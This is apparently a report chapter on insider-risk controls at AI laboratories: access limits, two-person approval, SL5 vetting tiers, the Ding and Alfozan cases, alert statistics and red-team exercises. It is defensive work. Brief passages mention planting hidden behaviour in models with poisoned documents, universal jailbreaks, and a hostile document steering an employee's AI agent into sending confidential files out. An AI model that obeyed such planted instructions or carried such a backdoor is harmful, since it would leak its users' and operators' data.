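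Temporary access gives staff a quick way to reach restricted material when they need it. An engineer asks for a particular file, giving a reason and an end time, and a colleague who understands the work approves the request. The system records the reason and withdraws the permission when the time runs out. Suppose 200 engineers each need a restricted system for four hours in a working month of 160 hours. If they all had standing access, a thief could get in at any time with any one of their passwords. Temporary access would reduce the number of accounts that could open the system to about five at a typical moment in working hours.

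Temporary access does less to stop an engineer who has decided to steal, because he will eventually have a genuine reason to open the file he wants. Recording his reason for each request still helps, because an investigator can compare that reason with what he did. The record is much less useful if approvers accept "debugging" every time.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes cuts in the number of staff and automated accounts with standing access to the places where the company keeps weights or customer data, as part of a wider security effort that began in April. The automated accounts are important because Anthropic's use of autonomous agents had outgrown its older access controls. The company gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the cuts were.

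By July 2025, OpenAI was reducing the number of employees who could see sensitive information, such as details of algorithms and new products, and limiting where they could discuss it. The company calls this "information tenting". It had also installed fingerprint scanners around its offices and blocked its computers from making outside connections without approval. Wilkins describes these measures in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, which summarises a *Financial Times* report from that month.

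Tents can cover conversations, which file permissions cannot. A fingerprint scanner stops someone with a borrowed badge, but not an authorised person who talks too much. The tents also don't seem to have resolved concerns about the code. Sixteen months later, Reuters' sources were still worried about how widely information was available inside OpenAI, although one of them agreed with the company that it had restricted access to sensitive work.

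### What a smaller group is worth

An invented example shows roughly how much it helps to give fewer people access. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of being compromised, whether through bribery, blackmail or a stolen password, independently of the others. The chance that none of *n* people is compromised in a year is 0.999^*n*, so the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is about 63% for 1,000 people and about 5% for 50.

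Nobody knows the true rate. If it were 0.01%, the chance of a compromise would be about 9.5% in the larger group and 0.5% in the smaller one, which would still be far safer. Attackers might also concentrate on the 50 people who kept their access. Even if that doubled each person's risk to 0.2%, the chance of a compromise among them would be about 9.5%, well below the larger group's 63%.

### Requiring two people for the most dangerous actions

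Some actions are so dangerous that no one should be able to take them alone. Clear examples are copying weights out of protected storage, changing the keys that protect them, and switching off the logs. Changing the data for an important training run may be another. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) counts insiders among those who might plant hidden behaviour in a model. It cites Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to do this in models with up to 13 billion parameters, which suggests that one employee could do it alone.

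In the invented example, suppose a theft now requires any two people with access to act together. The chance that at least two of the *n* people with access are compromised in the same year is 1 − 0.999^*n* − *n* × 0.001 × 0.999^(*n*−1).

| People with access | Yearly risk if one person can act alone | Yearly risk if any two must act together |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |

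The two-person rule helps much more when the group is small. A group of 1,000 people has almost 500,000 possible pairs, so it is fairly likely that two of them are compromised, while a group of 50 has only 1,225 pairs.

People who work together aren't independent, however. A compromised engineer might recruit a friend, pressure a junior colleague or give an honest approver a false explanation. If this works one time in ten, it adds about 0.5% to the yearly risk for the group of 50, which is four times the figure in the table. If approvers approve half of all requests without reading them, the risk is nearly 2.5%, and requiring a second person has only halved it.

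*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of protections against the most capable states, calls for software to enforce two-person approval, for example by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone. It also repeats advice from NIST, the American standards agency, to rotate the duty among staff, which makes it harder for two people to collude. An approver should also be free to refuse without harming their career, so an engineer's direct subordinate is a poor choice.

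NIST also warns that waiting for a second person could endanger the public in some emergencies. A laboratory could let any one operator shut down a misbehaving model but require two people to restart it.

### Vetting in proportion to access

*Practical application of trustworthiness screening in regulated industries* (Kilbride, 2026) describes three ways vetting can work, labelled deter, detect and deny. Some dishonest people won't apply if they expect checks, some checks turn up problems that an interview would miss, and an employer who learns of a problem can keep the person away from sensitive work. Britain's baseline standard for government-related work covers identity, the right to work, employment history and criminal records. These checks may catch an applicant with a false name or an invented career, but they won't catch an honest engineer who is blackmailed three years later.

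Deeper checks cost money and intrude on people's lives, so it makes sense to reserve them for those who could do the most harm. The SL5 Standard is the most detailed public proposal for doing this at AI laboratories. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a project of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, and is named after the top level of RAND's scale. Version 0.1, from March 2026, adapts NIST's catalogue of security controls. Its acknowledgements include Dane Stuckey of OpenAI and Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which according to the draft doesn't imply endorsement. Their inclusion also doesn't show that either company follows the proposals.

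Under the draft, a laboratory assigns every position a Sensitivity Level, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to its access to the most sensitive models and to critical infrastructure. It reviews these levels every year and whenever a job changes significantly. The vetting control requires the laboratory to screen people before they receive access, and again at fixed intervals, when they move to a higher level, or when monitoring raises a concern. Everyone completes a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long questionnaire the US government uses for security clearances.

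| Tier | Obligations in the access agreement | Other features in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Confidentiality; acceptance of monitoring | Ordinary corporate access; new screening every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | The same as SenL-1 | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits, as at SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Adds reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs | More vetting and monitoring than SenL-2 |
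| SenL-4 | Adds notice of travel and acceptance of two-person approval | Verified interviews with the employee and with referees; needs an escort in the most protected areas |
| SenL-5 | Adds special rules for custodians of weights and restrictions after leaving | Interviews as at SenL-4; intensive monitoring; new screening every 13 months; may enter the most protected areas without an escort, but never alone |

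The full definitions are in a separate framework document. Even the outline shows that the tiers differ much more in duties and monitoring than in how often staff are screened, since 13 months isn't much shorter than 18. At least one SenL-5 custodian must also take part in any two-person approval of operations on weights. That should raise the quality of the approvals, but it gives a spy good reason to target a very small number of custodians.

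### Government investigation or an industry scheme

The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a revised text of the vetting control, describes two ways to vet staff for the most sensitive posts. The first is a formal partnership in which the government would investigate staff and approve or reject them. The task force thinks this would give the strongest assurance, but the government would have to agree to take part, and new law might be needed. The second is the SenL scheme, which laboratories could run themselves, though it would work much better if the government shared information with them.

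Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and leave open whether it can ever be enough against top-priority operations by the most capable states. It is limited because it is less extensive than the government's own process. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, describes up to six steps in that process: a conditional job offer, a questionnaire, initial database checks, an investigation, a formal decision and continuous vetting. The checks draw on federal financial and law-enforcement databases. After approval, an automated system monitors seven categories of information for signs of trouble, including terrorism, foreign travel and suspicious financial activity.

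A private employer has only the records it can lawfully obtain and whatever the person being vetted and their referees choose to say. It can learn that an applicant left a job suddenly, but an intelligence agency might know that the applicant's business partner works for a foreign service. A skilled spy would presumably prepare answers for the questionnaire and interviews, so information the applicant doesn't control is especially valuable.

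Laboratories can't obtain clearances on their own either, because a government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the applicant. The American government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet* says that national-security vetting covers positions that could materially affect national security "with or without access to classified information". That arguably describes a custodian of frontier model weights, but the rule covers government work, and extending it to purely commercial jobs may need the new legal authority that the task force mentions.

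Others have also proposed government help with vetting. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* makes personnel security one of five parts of a proposed national programme, and *AI Security Priorities* recommends vetting adapted to AI as an area for public-private cooperation. But the experts in the *AI Security Priorities* project did not rate vetting among the ten most important areas. Perhaps they thought other measures would achieve more, or doubted that a workable scheme would come soon.

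Timing may be a problem for both routes. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the aim is to let laboratories activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to do so. A laboratory that began interviewing its future custodians only after that decision could easily miss the deadline. The draft allows provisional access, with extra safeguards, while vetting continues, but the laboratory would face considerable pressure to make that access permanent if the person being vetted were a key engineer.

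There is no evidence yet that either route catches spies at AI laboratories. Even a good government investigation only reduces the chance of a bad hire, so relaxing access limits for people who have passed would be a mistake.

### When people move or leave

Departures are easier to handle than transfers, because the human resources department knows the date. The laboratory should revoke the person's access the same day, including keys, open sessions and automated jobs that run under their name. Transfers are easier to overlook because the person is still a trusted colleague, the old team may want their help for a few weeks, and nobody is in a hurry to remove the old permissions. After four transfers, an engineer may have more access than anyone would have approved in one request.

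The draft SL5 Standard partly addresses this by requiring people to sign a new access agreement when their level changes. A laboratory could go further and automatically end all of a person's old permissions on the day they transfer, leaving the new manager to request what the job needs.

A laboratory cannot take back what former staff remember. The draft's post-employment restrictions apply only to SenL-5 and may be difficult to enforce. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally does not enforce agreements not to join a competitor, although departing staff must still protect trade secrets. Limiting how much each person learns is more reliable, at least for the few ideas the laboratory thinks are worth the trouble of keeping secret.

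### Executives and security administrators

Executives and security administrators can often override all of these controls. An executive can order an exception, or ask for one in a way that an employee doesn't feel able to refuse. A security administrator may not need permission, because she can grant herself access and perhaps alter the record afterwards.

Basing executives' access on their work solves much of the problem. A chief executive rarely needs to open a file of weights, so their account does not need permission to do so. SenL tiers depend on a position's access, not its rank, so an executive with no access to sensitive systems could reasonably have a low tier for those systems. However, executives know the company's plans and its most valuable ideas, and Alfozan allegedly planted the microphone in a room where they met. A laboratory therefore leaves an important gap if it vets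 its custodians thoroughly but barely vets its chief executive.

Somebody also has to be able to refuse an executive. An emergency override might require a second approver from outside the executive's chain of command, expire after a few hours, and go automatically to a board committee for review. These rules wouldn't stop a determined chief executive with a friendly board, but at least someone else would know about the override.

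Administrators need technical limits because they run the systems that limit everyone else. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs, which would let investigators see what an administrator had done even if she tried to hide it. The two-person rule should also cover changes to the access system, since otherwise one administrator could remove the requirement that two people be involved in copying the weights.

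The SL5 draft lets a laboratory's own chief security officer or site security manager certify the protected facilities, but leaves open whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance. An executive who controls the certifying officer's budget could influence the result without using the access system.

### Nationality

The reported warning signs in the Alfozan case were an outside approach and searches for information about executives. Alfozan is a Saudi citizen, and Reuters reports that he had regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted to hire him for an AI company starting up in the kingdom. The case will make some people want to keep foreign nationals away from sensitive work, but a security team could look for both warning signs in an employee of any nationality.

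Excluding everyone from a particular country is legally risky. American law prohibits many employers from discriminating by national origin and restricts discrimination by citizenship status. The exceptions include jobs for which a law or government contract requires citizenship, but not a company's own unease about a country. Leading laboratories also recruit from all over the world, so they would lose a lot of talent, some of which might go to their competitors.

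Excluding foreign nationals would also be an inefficient way to reduce risk. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that 400 of 1,000 staff are foreign nationals and that each is twice as likely to be compromised as a citizen, at 0.2% a year instead of 0.1%. If all 1,000 have access, the laboratory would expect 1.4 people with access to be compromised each year. Excluding all 400 foreign nationals would reduce this to 0.6, and limiting access to 50 people with the same mix of nationalities would reduce it to 0.07. So even somebody who believes that foreign nationals are a greater risk should start by reducing access.

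It is fairer to ask everyone in the same kind of post the same questions. The SL5 draft calls for all staff from SenL-3 upwards to report foreign contacts, whatever passport they hold, which is sensible because a foreign government can also threaten a citizen's relatives abroad. An employee in that position needs someone to turn to, and will be less likely to ask for help if reporting the threat means losing their job.

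Even when every candidate answers the same questions, investigators can't verify all the answers equally well. An investigator in California may easily confirm ten years of work in Seattle but be unable to confirm ten years in a country that doesn't share records. Thiergart and colleagues list screening standards for non-US citizens and overseas offices as an open question. The SL5 draft's personnel section omits NIST's separate, optional control for citizenship requirements, listed as PS-3(4) in the Open Security Architecture catalogue. Later versions could add it, since the first version covers only measures that need years of preparation.

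Government vetting could make matters worse, because American security clearances generally go only to citizens. A laboratory that required clearances for its custodians would learn more about the citizens among them but might have to exclude everyone else, unless the government created a different kind of approval.

### The cost to research

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders under such strong competition "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Access limits take time. If 1,000 researchers each lose 15 minutes a day to requests and approvals, the laboratory loses 250 hours a day, about the work of 31 people. It may lose more from the conversations the limits prevent. For example, a researcher who can't see another team's failed experiment may repeat it. Reuters notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have kept a fairly open research culture to attract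 staff and encourage the creativity behind breakthroughs.

On the other side, a stolen method can help a competitor for years, and a laboratory that loses its lead also loses much of the benefit of having moved quickly. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google employee charged with stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. Neither side of the argument has good measurements, because laboratories haven't published how much research time their restrictions take up and nobody can count the thefts those restrictions prevented.

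Security restrictions slow work much more for some assets than for others. Most researchers never need to copy a file of weights, so a strict rule about copying would slow down few of them. If only 50 people face a 15-minute delay each day, the daily loss is about 12 hours. Restricting ordinary research discussion would disrupt work far more and be less certain to succeed. It therefore seems reasonable to be very strict about weights, keys, access systems and the data for important training runs, to use restricted groups for a few especially valuable ideas, and to leave most other research open within the company.

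Thiergart and colleagues divide the work similarly. They place systems with direct access to the most sensitive weights in isolated "Weight Enclaves", where all code must pass testing and carry a cryptographic signature before it runs. Researchers can try out new code quickly outside the enclaves, but still within a protected network.

Some safety researchers would work under the stricter rules, though. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, needs direct access to weights, so the draft puts it inside the enclaves and prohibits interactive coding there. A researcher who wants to follow up a strange result would have to write the next test, get it approved and come back later. If the laboratory is about to release the model, it should give those approvals priority, or the release may go ahead before the researcher has an answer.

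## Detecting and investigating suspected insiders

Even when a laboratory limits access tightly, some people's jobs require enough access that they could do serious harm. Its insider-risk team therefore has to notice misuse and find out what happened, knowing that most people who look suspicious have done nothing wrong.

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their investigators' duties in job advertisements but say little about how a case proceeds. Google's methods are better documented because of a criminal case against one of its software engineers, Linwei Ding. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes what Google logged, what it noticed and how it responded. It is the prosecutors' account, although a jury later convicted Ding.

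### From a signal to a closed case

Many investigations start with logs of employee activity. According to the indictment, Google recorded when and where employees used their badges, the IP addresses they logged in from, and their file transfers to outside storage services. It put the access records in one database, which automated tools and human analysts regularly checked. Combining the records let the system detect when an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account connected from another. It then produced an "Impossible Location Signal" and notified the security team.

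Google also had a data-loss prevention system, which monitors information leaving the network. Many companies add behaviour analytics, software that compares what a person does with what they or their colleagues normally do. It might flag an engineer who suddenly opens ten times as many documents as usual. Colleagues are another source of information, since they may see things that logs don't record.

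An analyst then looks for an ordinary explanation. The engineer may have joined a new project, or a manager may have asked for the files. The analyst shouldn't need to read anyone's messages at this stage, and should write down why they dismissed the alert or passed it on.

A laboratory should need more than an odd pattern of activity to open a case against a named person. It could set a written threshold, such as two independent signs of misuse or one serious event, like an unexplained copy of model weights. Without a threshold, the decision will depend on who is on duty and what they think of the person.

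Once a case is open, lawyers decide which records the investigators may lawfully read, and the personnel department can supply context missing from the logs, such as a recent transfer. The investigators copy logs before they are routinely deleted, and record who handles each device because a court may want proof that nobody altered the evidence. It can also clear an innocent employee. Interviewers do better to ask the employee for an explanation before presenting a theory. The case may end with an apology, training for a careless employee, reduced access, dismissal or a call to the police. Afterwards, somebody who didn't work on the case should ask what the laboratory missed.

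Neither the indictment nor the laboratories' advertisements make clear who may authorise each step. The table shows one reasonable arrangement.

| Step | Who does it | Who should authorise it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing an alert | Analyst | Nobody case by case; a written policy that the lawyers have approved |
| Opening a case on a named person | Investigator | Head of insider risk, with a company lawyer |
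| Preserving logs and company devices | Investigator | Head of insider risk |
| Reading the person's messages or files | Investigator | A company lawyer, for a stated purpose and period |
| Cutting off access in an emergency | Security lead on duty | The same lead, with a review by legal and personnel staff within a day |
| Interviewing the person | Investigator and a personnel officer | Legal and personnel departments together |
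| Disciplining or dismissing the person | Manager | Head of personnel, on legal advice |
| Referring the case to the police | Company lawyer | General counsel, the company's chief lawyer |
| Closing the case and reviewing it | Somebody outside the case | Head of security and general counsel |

The security lead can cut off access without anyone else's approval because an hour's delay may matter and the company can easily restore access later. Someone other than the investigator should approve a dismissal, because it is much harder to undo and an investigator who has spent weeks building a case is a poor judge of whether it is strong enough. If the suspect is an executive or works in security, a board committee should replace whoever would normally give approval. Any case that may involve a report of wrongdoing should also go to the lawyers early, because the law may protect the report.

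### Why most flagged people are innocent

An invented example shows why the threshold matters. Suppose a laboratory has 5,000 staff, five of whom are harmful insiders, and its detection system flags 80% of the insiders and 1% of everyone else. It will flag four insiders and about 50 innocent people, so only about 7% of those flagged will be harmful insiders.

| Change to the example | Insiders flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are guilty |
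|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| The system catches every insider | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| The false-alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Analysts clear 90% of the innocent people, and 10% of the insiders by mistake | 3.6 on average | 5 | 42% |

Cutting false alarms greatly improves the odds that a flagged person is an insider, while catching the last insider barely changes them. Careful review by analysts helps nearly as much as a tenfold improvement in the software, though it sometimes clears a guilty person. Even after that review, more than half of the remaining suspects are innocent, so most dismissals at this point would be mistakes.

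Reviewing 54 people for eight hours each takes 432 hours, about 400 of them spent on innocent people. That is manageable once a year. But if the system wrongly flags 1% of innocent employees every month, analysts must review about 600 false alarms a year, enough to keep more than two of them busy full-time. An innocent employee would have about an 11% chance of being flagged at least once a year, assuming errors are independent from month to month. Analysts who have cleared hundreds of people in a row may also stop looking carefully and miss a real insider.

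False alarms may also fall unfairly on some groups. Suppose 1,000 of the staff often travel abroad to see their families, and the system wrongly flags 3% of them but only 0.5% of the other 4,000. There are still about 50 false alarms, but 30 of them concern the travellers, who make up a fifth of the workforce. The average error rate would not show this, so a laboratory should check the rate separately for groups whose ordinary behaviour the software is likely to flag as unusual.

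Nobody knows how many insiders a real laboratory has. Randy Watt, who runs a firm that assesses companies' security, told *The Wall Street Journal*, in an article carried by Mint, that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". That is a guess. If only one of the 5,000 were an insider, fewer than 2% of the flagged people would be guilty.

### How Google found out about Linwei Ding

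Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres where it trains AI models, so his job gave him authorised access to confidential material about them. From May 2022 to early May 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* gives the total as more than 2,000 pages. The files covered the design of Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a special network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The charges concerned this infrastructure, not model weights. During that year he also discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began setting up another, without telling Google about either.

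Google didn't detect these uploads at the time. In December 2023, while Ding was in China, he uploaded more files to a second personal account, and Google noticed. On 8 December he told a company investigator that he had wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave Google. He also signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted everything that belonged to the company.

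On 14 December he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned. Around 29 December Google learned that he had appeared at an investors' conference in Beijing as the chief executive of his own company. It then suspended his access, locked his laptop and searched his network history, where it found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Investigators also checked the entrance camera footage, which showed that badge records placing him in his American office that month were wrong. One of those records was for 8 December, the day he spoke to the investigator. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

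About three weeks passed between the interview and the discovery of the main theft. According to the evidence at trial, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer during that time, after he had signed the statement and less than two weeks before he resigned. The logs that exposed him already existed on 8 December, and Google could have searched them then without accusing him of anything. That is easier to see in hindsight, since plenty of people who give an investigator an innocent explanation are telling the truth. A laboratory could adopt two simple rules from this case: investigators who confirm a forbidden transfer search the person's earlier activity before accepting a promise to delete the files, and the personnel department tells investigators immediately if someone they recently interviewed resigns.

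In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions in August because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stand. In September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the judge calling the theft a "systematic, brazen effort", although the sentence was far below the maximum of ten years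 per count.

Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the American government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

At trial the defence argued that the documents weren't legally trade secrets and that prosecutors were turning Google's employment rules into criminal law. "You can be a bad employee," the defence lawyer told the jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The jury rejected that defence, but the distinction is useful to investigators because breaking a company rule may justify dismissal without being a crime. Even proving a theft doesn't establish who was meant to benefit. An internal report is safer if it describes only what the person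 did.

### The recording device at OpenAI

Prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025, with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, a crime under a federal recording statute. As of late November 2026, they had not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government. The Straits Times reports that he pleaded not guilty on 6 November.

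OpenAI employees found the listening device on 30 September behind a television in an executive conference room, about two days after it was installed, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. The room had no camera. AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that footage from elsewhere in the building allegedly showed Alfozan, an OpenAI employee, near the room, which he was not authorized to use, about six times in September. OpenAI says it also used its own models to study the device and work out where it came from. The company put a camera in the room, and on 5 October the camera allegedly recorded him entering and checking behind the television. That day, security staff opened a bag he had left unattended and found a similar device beside his identification. The FBI arrested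 him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day.

By OpenAI's own account, employees had found the device before the models were used. AI may still have helped, and the company presents the case as an example of how it can help with security. The criminal complaint also alleges that Alfozan asked an internal tool about meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars. Anyone who organises meetings might ask the same things, so an alert for such questions would have flagged a large part of the company. Records of these questions are much more informative once investigators have another reason to look at a particular person.

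In October prosecutors warned of possible "additional serious charges" and said Alfozan's conduct would be criminal whether he wanted to enrich himself or help a foreign government, according to AFP's *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026). But in November the defence said in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" for the theories that he stole trade secrets or worked as a Saudi agent, according to CNBC reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

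On 24 November Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, saying there was "no spy story" at that point. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that at the same hearing a prosecutor said one of his devices held 540 recordings and claimed that dozens were of OpenAI meetings. The prosecutor also said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. An engineer may have such material for his work, so its presence alone doesn't prove theft. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The court has set the trial for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay. He faces up to five years in prison if convicted, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026).

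### When to confront a suspect

Google interviewed Ding within a week of his upload. OpenAI seems to have gathered evidence and gone to the FBI before it confronted Alfozan. An older case at Twitter shows the danger of speaking to the suspect first. In December 2015, managers there confronted an engineer, Ali Alzabarah, about accessing users' accounts without permission, and put him on leave. He then left for Saudi Arabia, according to an indictment described in Courthouse News' *Man Accused of Helping Saudi Arabia Spy on Twitter Critics*. Prosecutors accuse him of looking up the private data of more than 6,000 users for the Saudi government, and he has never stood trial. Prosecutors cited Alzabarah's departure in arguing against releasing Alfozan, who had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh before his arrest. Alfozan's lawyer replied that his client had an interview for American citizenship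 in November.

A laboratory can't call the FBI about every alert, because most of the people investigated would be innocent. But before any interview, a company lawyer could ask whether the suspected conduct would be a serious crime and whether the person could easily destroy evidence or leave the country. If both are true, it makes sense to consult the police first. While the laboratory waits, a suspect who keeps full access can keep doing harm, but suddenly removing that access may alert them. The general counsel and the head of security should decide together what to do, because an investigator may care most about completing the case.

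### Lawsuits over departing staff

Disputes about former staff more often reach civil courts, where a company can sue without persuading a prosecutor. Elon Musk's company xAI has sued OpenAI, alleging that it obtained trade secrets by hiring xAI's employees. In January 2026 Judge Rita Lin tentatively concluded that she should dismiss the complaint because it had not shown a direct link between the hiring and any misuse of xAI's secrets, according to The Vibes' *Federal Judge signals likely dismissal of xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Her view was not a ruling and did not settle what the employees did.

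xAI has also accused an individual engineer who went to OpenAI of taking confidential files, and OpenAI and Apple have been in litigation over similar claims about poached staff. All of these remain allegations. Judge Lin's objection does suggest what investigators need when somebody leaves for a competitor. Proof that the person copied files may support a case against them, but a case against the new employer also needs evidence that it sought, received or used the files. The old employer's logs are unlikely to contain that.

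The hiring laboratory also has an interest in preventing such cases. It can tell recruits in writing to bring nothing from their last job, and ask their new managers not to question them about a competitor's methods. If a recruit uploads a former employer's documents anyway, the same data-loss tools could help find them.

### Training staff to recognise an approach

OpenAI warns its employees that spies may try to recruit or question them. In one training scenario, reported by the *Journal*, an employee takes a child to a San Francisco playground, where a stranger who has also brought a child befriends the employee and gradually asks about work. Other sessions cover offers of money, eavesdropping in cafés and "honey pots" (agents who use sex or romance to get close to a target). Staff also learn precautions such as not wearing the company's logo outside the office and wiping whiteboards after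 meetings. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings about outsiders.

Training of this kind is meant for honest people, and it didn't stop Ding. Google trained all its employees to protect its intellectual property and had them sign a code of conduct, which Ding signed on his second day.

It also helps if staff know what to report and to whom. In the Twitter case, prosecutors said Ahmad Abouammo, who managed media partnerships, accepted a watch worth at least $20,000 from a Saudi official in 2014. He didn't report it, although company policy required him to. A jury convicted him in 2022. A clear rule gives honest employees an easy way out of an awkward friendship. Corrupt employees may still hide gifts, but they can't use ignorance of the rule as an excuse.

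Companies can't tell from attendance at these sessions whether anyone recognised a real approach. A rise in staff reports could mean that spies are trying harder, that employees have become more alert, or that they have begun to suspect foreigners over ordinary small talk. OpenAI could learn more by comparing how many reports from before and after a course turn out to be worth investigating, although real approaches are probably too rare for this to give a quick answer.

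### Keeping an insider-risk team together

Experienced investigators remember which alerts are usually harmless and which employee gave an odd explanation last year. When several of them leave at once, the team loses much of that knowledge because it isn't in the case records. For example, someone might read that an employee signed a promise to delete files but not know that a colleague had doubted it.

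For this reason, a 2025 press report that OpenAI had dismissed part of its insider-risk team attracted attention. The report is best treated as unconfirmed, and it would be unfair to blame any such dismissals for the recording device that employees found in 2026. A company may also dismiss people to rebuild a team with different skills. An OpenAI spokesperson told the *Journal* in October 2026 that the company maintains a security team with experience in insider risk, among other fields. This shows that the work continues, but not how many people do it or how long they have been there. In November OpenAI was advertising for a senior global security investigator with counter-intelligence skills, who could expand the team or replace someone who had left.

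A laboratory that reorganises such a team can limit the damage by having the old and new investigators work alongside each other for a few weeks and assigning every open case to a named person. It should also remove the departing investigators' access quickly, since they know what the laboratory monitors.

### What older research supports

Research on personnel security is much older than the AI laboratories, and much of it consists of case studies of people who were caught, especially Americans who spied on their own government. These studies broadly suggest that many spies did not plan to betray their employer when they took the job. Grievances, money troubles or an approach from an outsider came later, and colleagues often noticed something wrong but didn't report it. Ding's case fits part of this pattern, since he had worked at Google for three years before the first upload. The pattern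 supports paying attention to people after hiring, making it easy for colleagues to raise concerns, and offering help to staff who are in trouble before an outsider does.

Studies of convicted spies don't support scoring employees by their personal problems. They can show that many spies had debts or grievances, but not how many honest colleagues had them too. If a fifth of a 5,000-person company has money worries, that sign alone would flag 1,000 people.

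There is little public evidence on how well detection works inside AI laboratories. Behaviour analytics may do worse there than in a bank, because a researcher can have good reasons to read widely and work unusual hours. An employee's AI agent may also open thousands of documents under that employee's account, so an investigator has to find out whether the employee told it to. OpenAI and Anthropic could publish their false-alarm rates without naming anyone. They could also test detection by having an authorised employee make a harmless transfer that breaks the rules, and recording how long it takes before anyone contacts the employee.

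## Organising a red team against the laboratory's own systems

A security red team has an organisation's permission to attack its systems. The team tries to reach something valuable while the defenders, most of whom don't know about the exercise, try to stop it. The laboratory learns whether an attacker could get in and how long its staff would take to notice, whereas having an employee make one forbidden transfer tests only a single alert.

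### Two kinds of red-teaming

The press often uses "red-teaming" for work other than testing the security of a laboratory's own systems. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*, from December 2025, was about OpenAI's efforts to stop criminals using its models for cyberattacks, which included hiring outside red-teaming organisations. That is closer to model red-teaming, which tests a model's behaviour with hostile or unusual inputs.

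Model red-teamers try to get a model to give help it should refuse, while security red-teamers try to reach files, accounts or rooms that should be closed to them, and may never query the model. A laboratory can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other, so good results from model red-teaming are almost no evidence of whether a thief could copy the weights.

OpenAI and Anthropic each run separate bug bounty programmes for security flaws and safety problems. OpenAI's security programme, hosted on the website Bugcrowd, excludes most complaints about what a model writes because these "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". In March 2026 OpenAI opened a second programme for safety and abuse problems (OpenAI, 2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*, someone who gains access to data or features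 beyond their permissions should report it to the security programme, while someone who manipulates an AI agent into harmful actions should use the safety programme. Anthropic has one programme for technical flaws in its systems and an invitation-only one for "universal jailbreaks", inputs that get past Claude's safety protections, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

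Some problems belong to both kinds of testing. If a hostile document persuades an employee's AI agent to send confidential files to a stranger, that is both a model failure and a data leak. One OpenAI team sorts reports for both programmes and can move them between the two. A laboratory needs a similar arrangement for its internal testers, or each group may assume the other is dealing with the problem.

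### Setting up an exercise

An exercise needs a question with a clear answer, such as "Can an ordinary employee's account reach the protected research store?" That question covers both a dishonest employee and an outsider with a stolen password, and because the testers start with an account, they don't have to spend weeks getting into the building or the network first. "Test our security" is too vague, since good testers will always find something and the laboratory won't know whether it matters.

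The laboratory then writes the rules of engagement, which list the exercise's targets, the permitted actions, the people to contact and the conditions for stopping. OpenAI publishes rules of this kind for outside testers on Bugcrowd. Testers must keep to the listed systems, use only their own accounts unless OpenAI authorises more, and stop and report immediately if a weakness exposes other people's data or confidential company data.

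Internal testers need to be allowed to try to get into the laboratory's research stores, because they can't otherwise find out whether those stores are protected. The laboratory can avoid most of the risk of exposing research by planting a file with no real content in each store. Testers prove they got in by reading that file, so they don't have to open any actual research.

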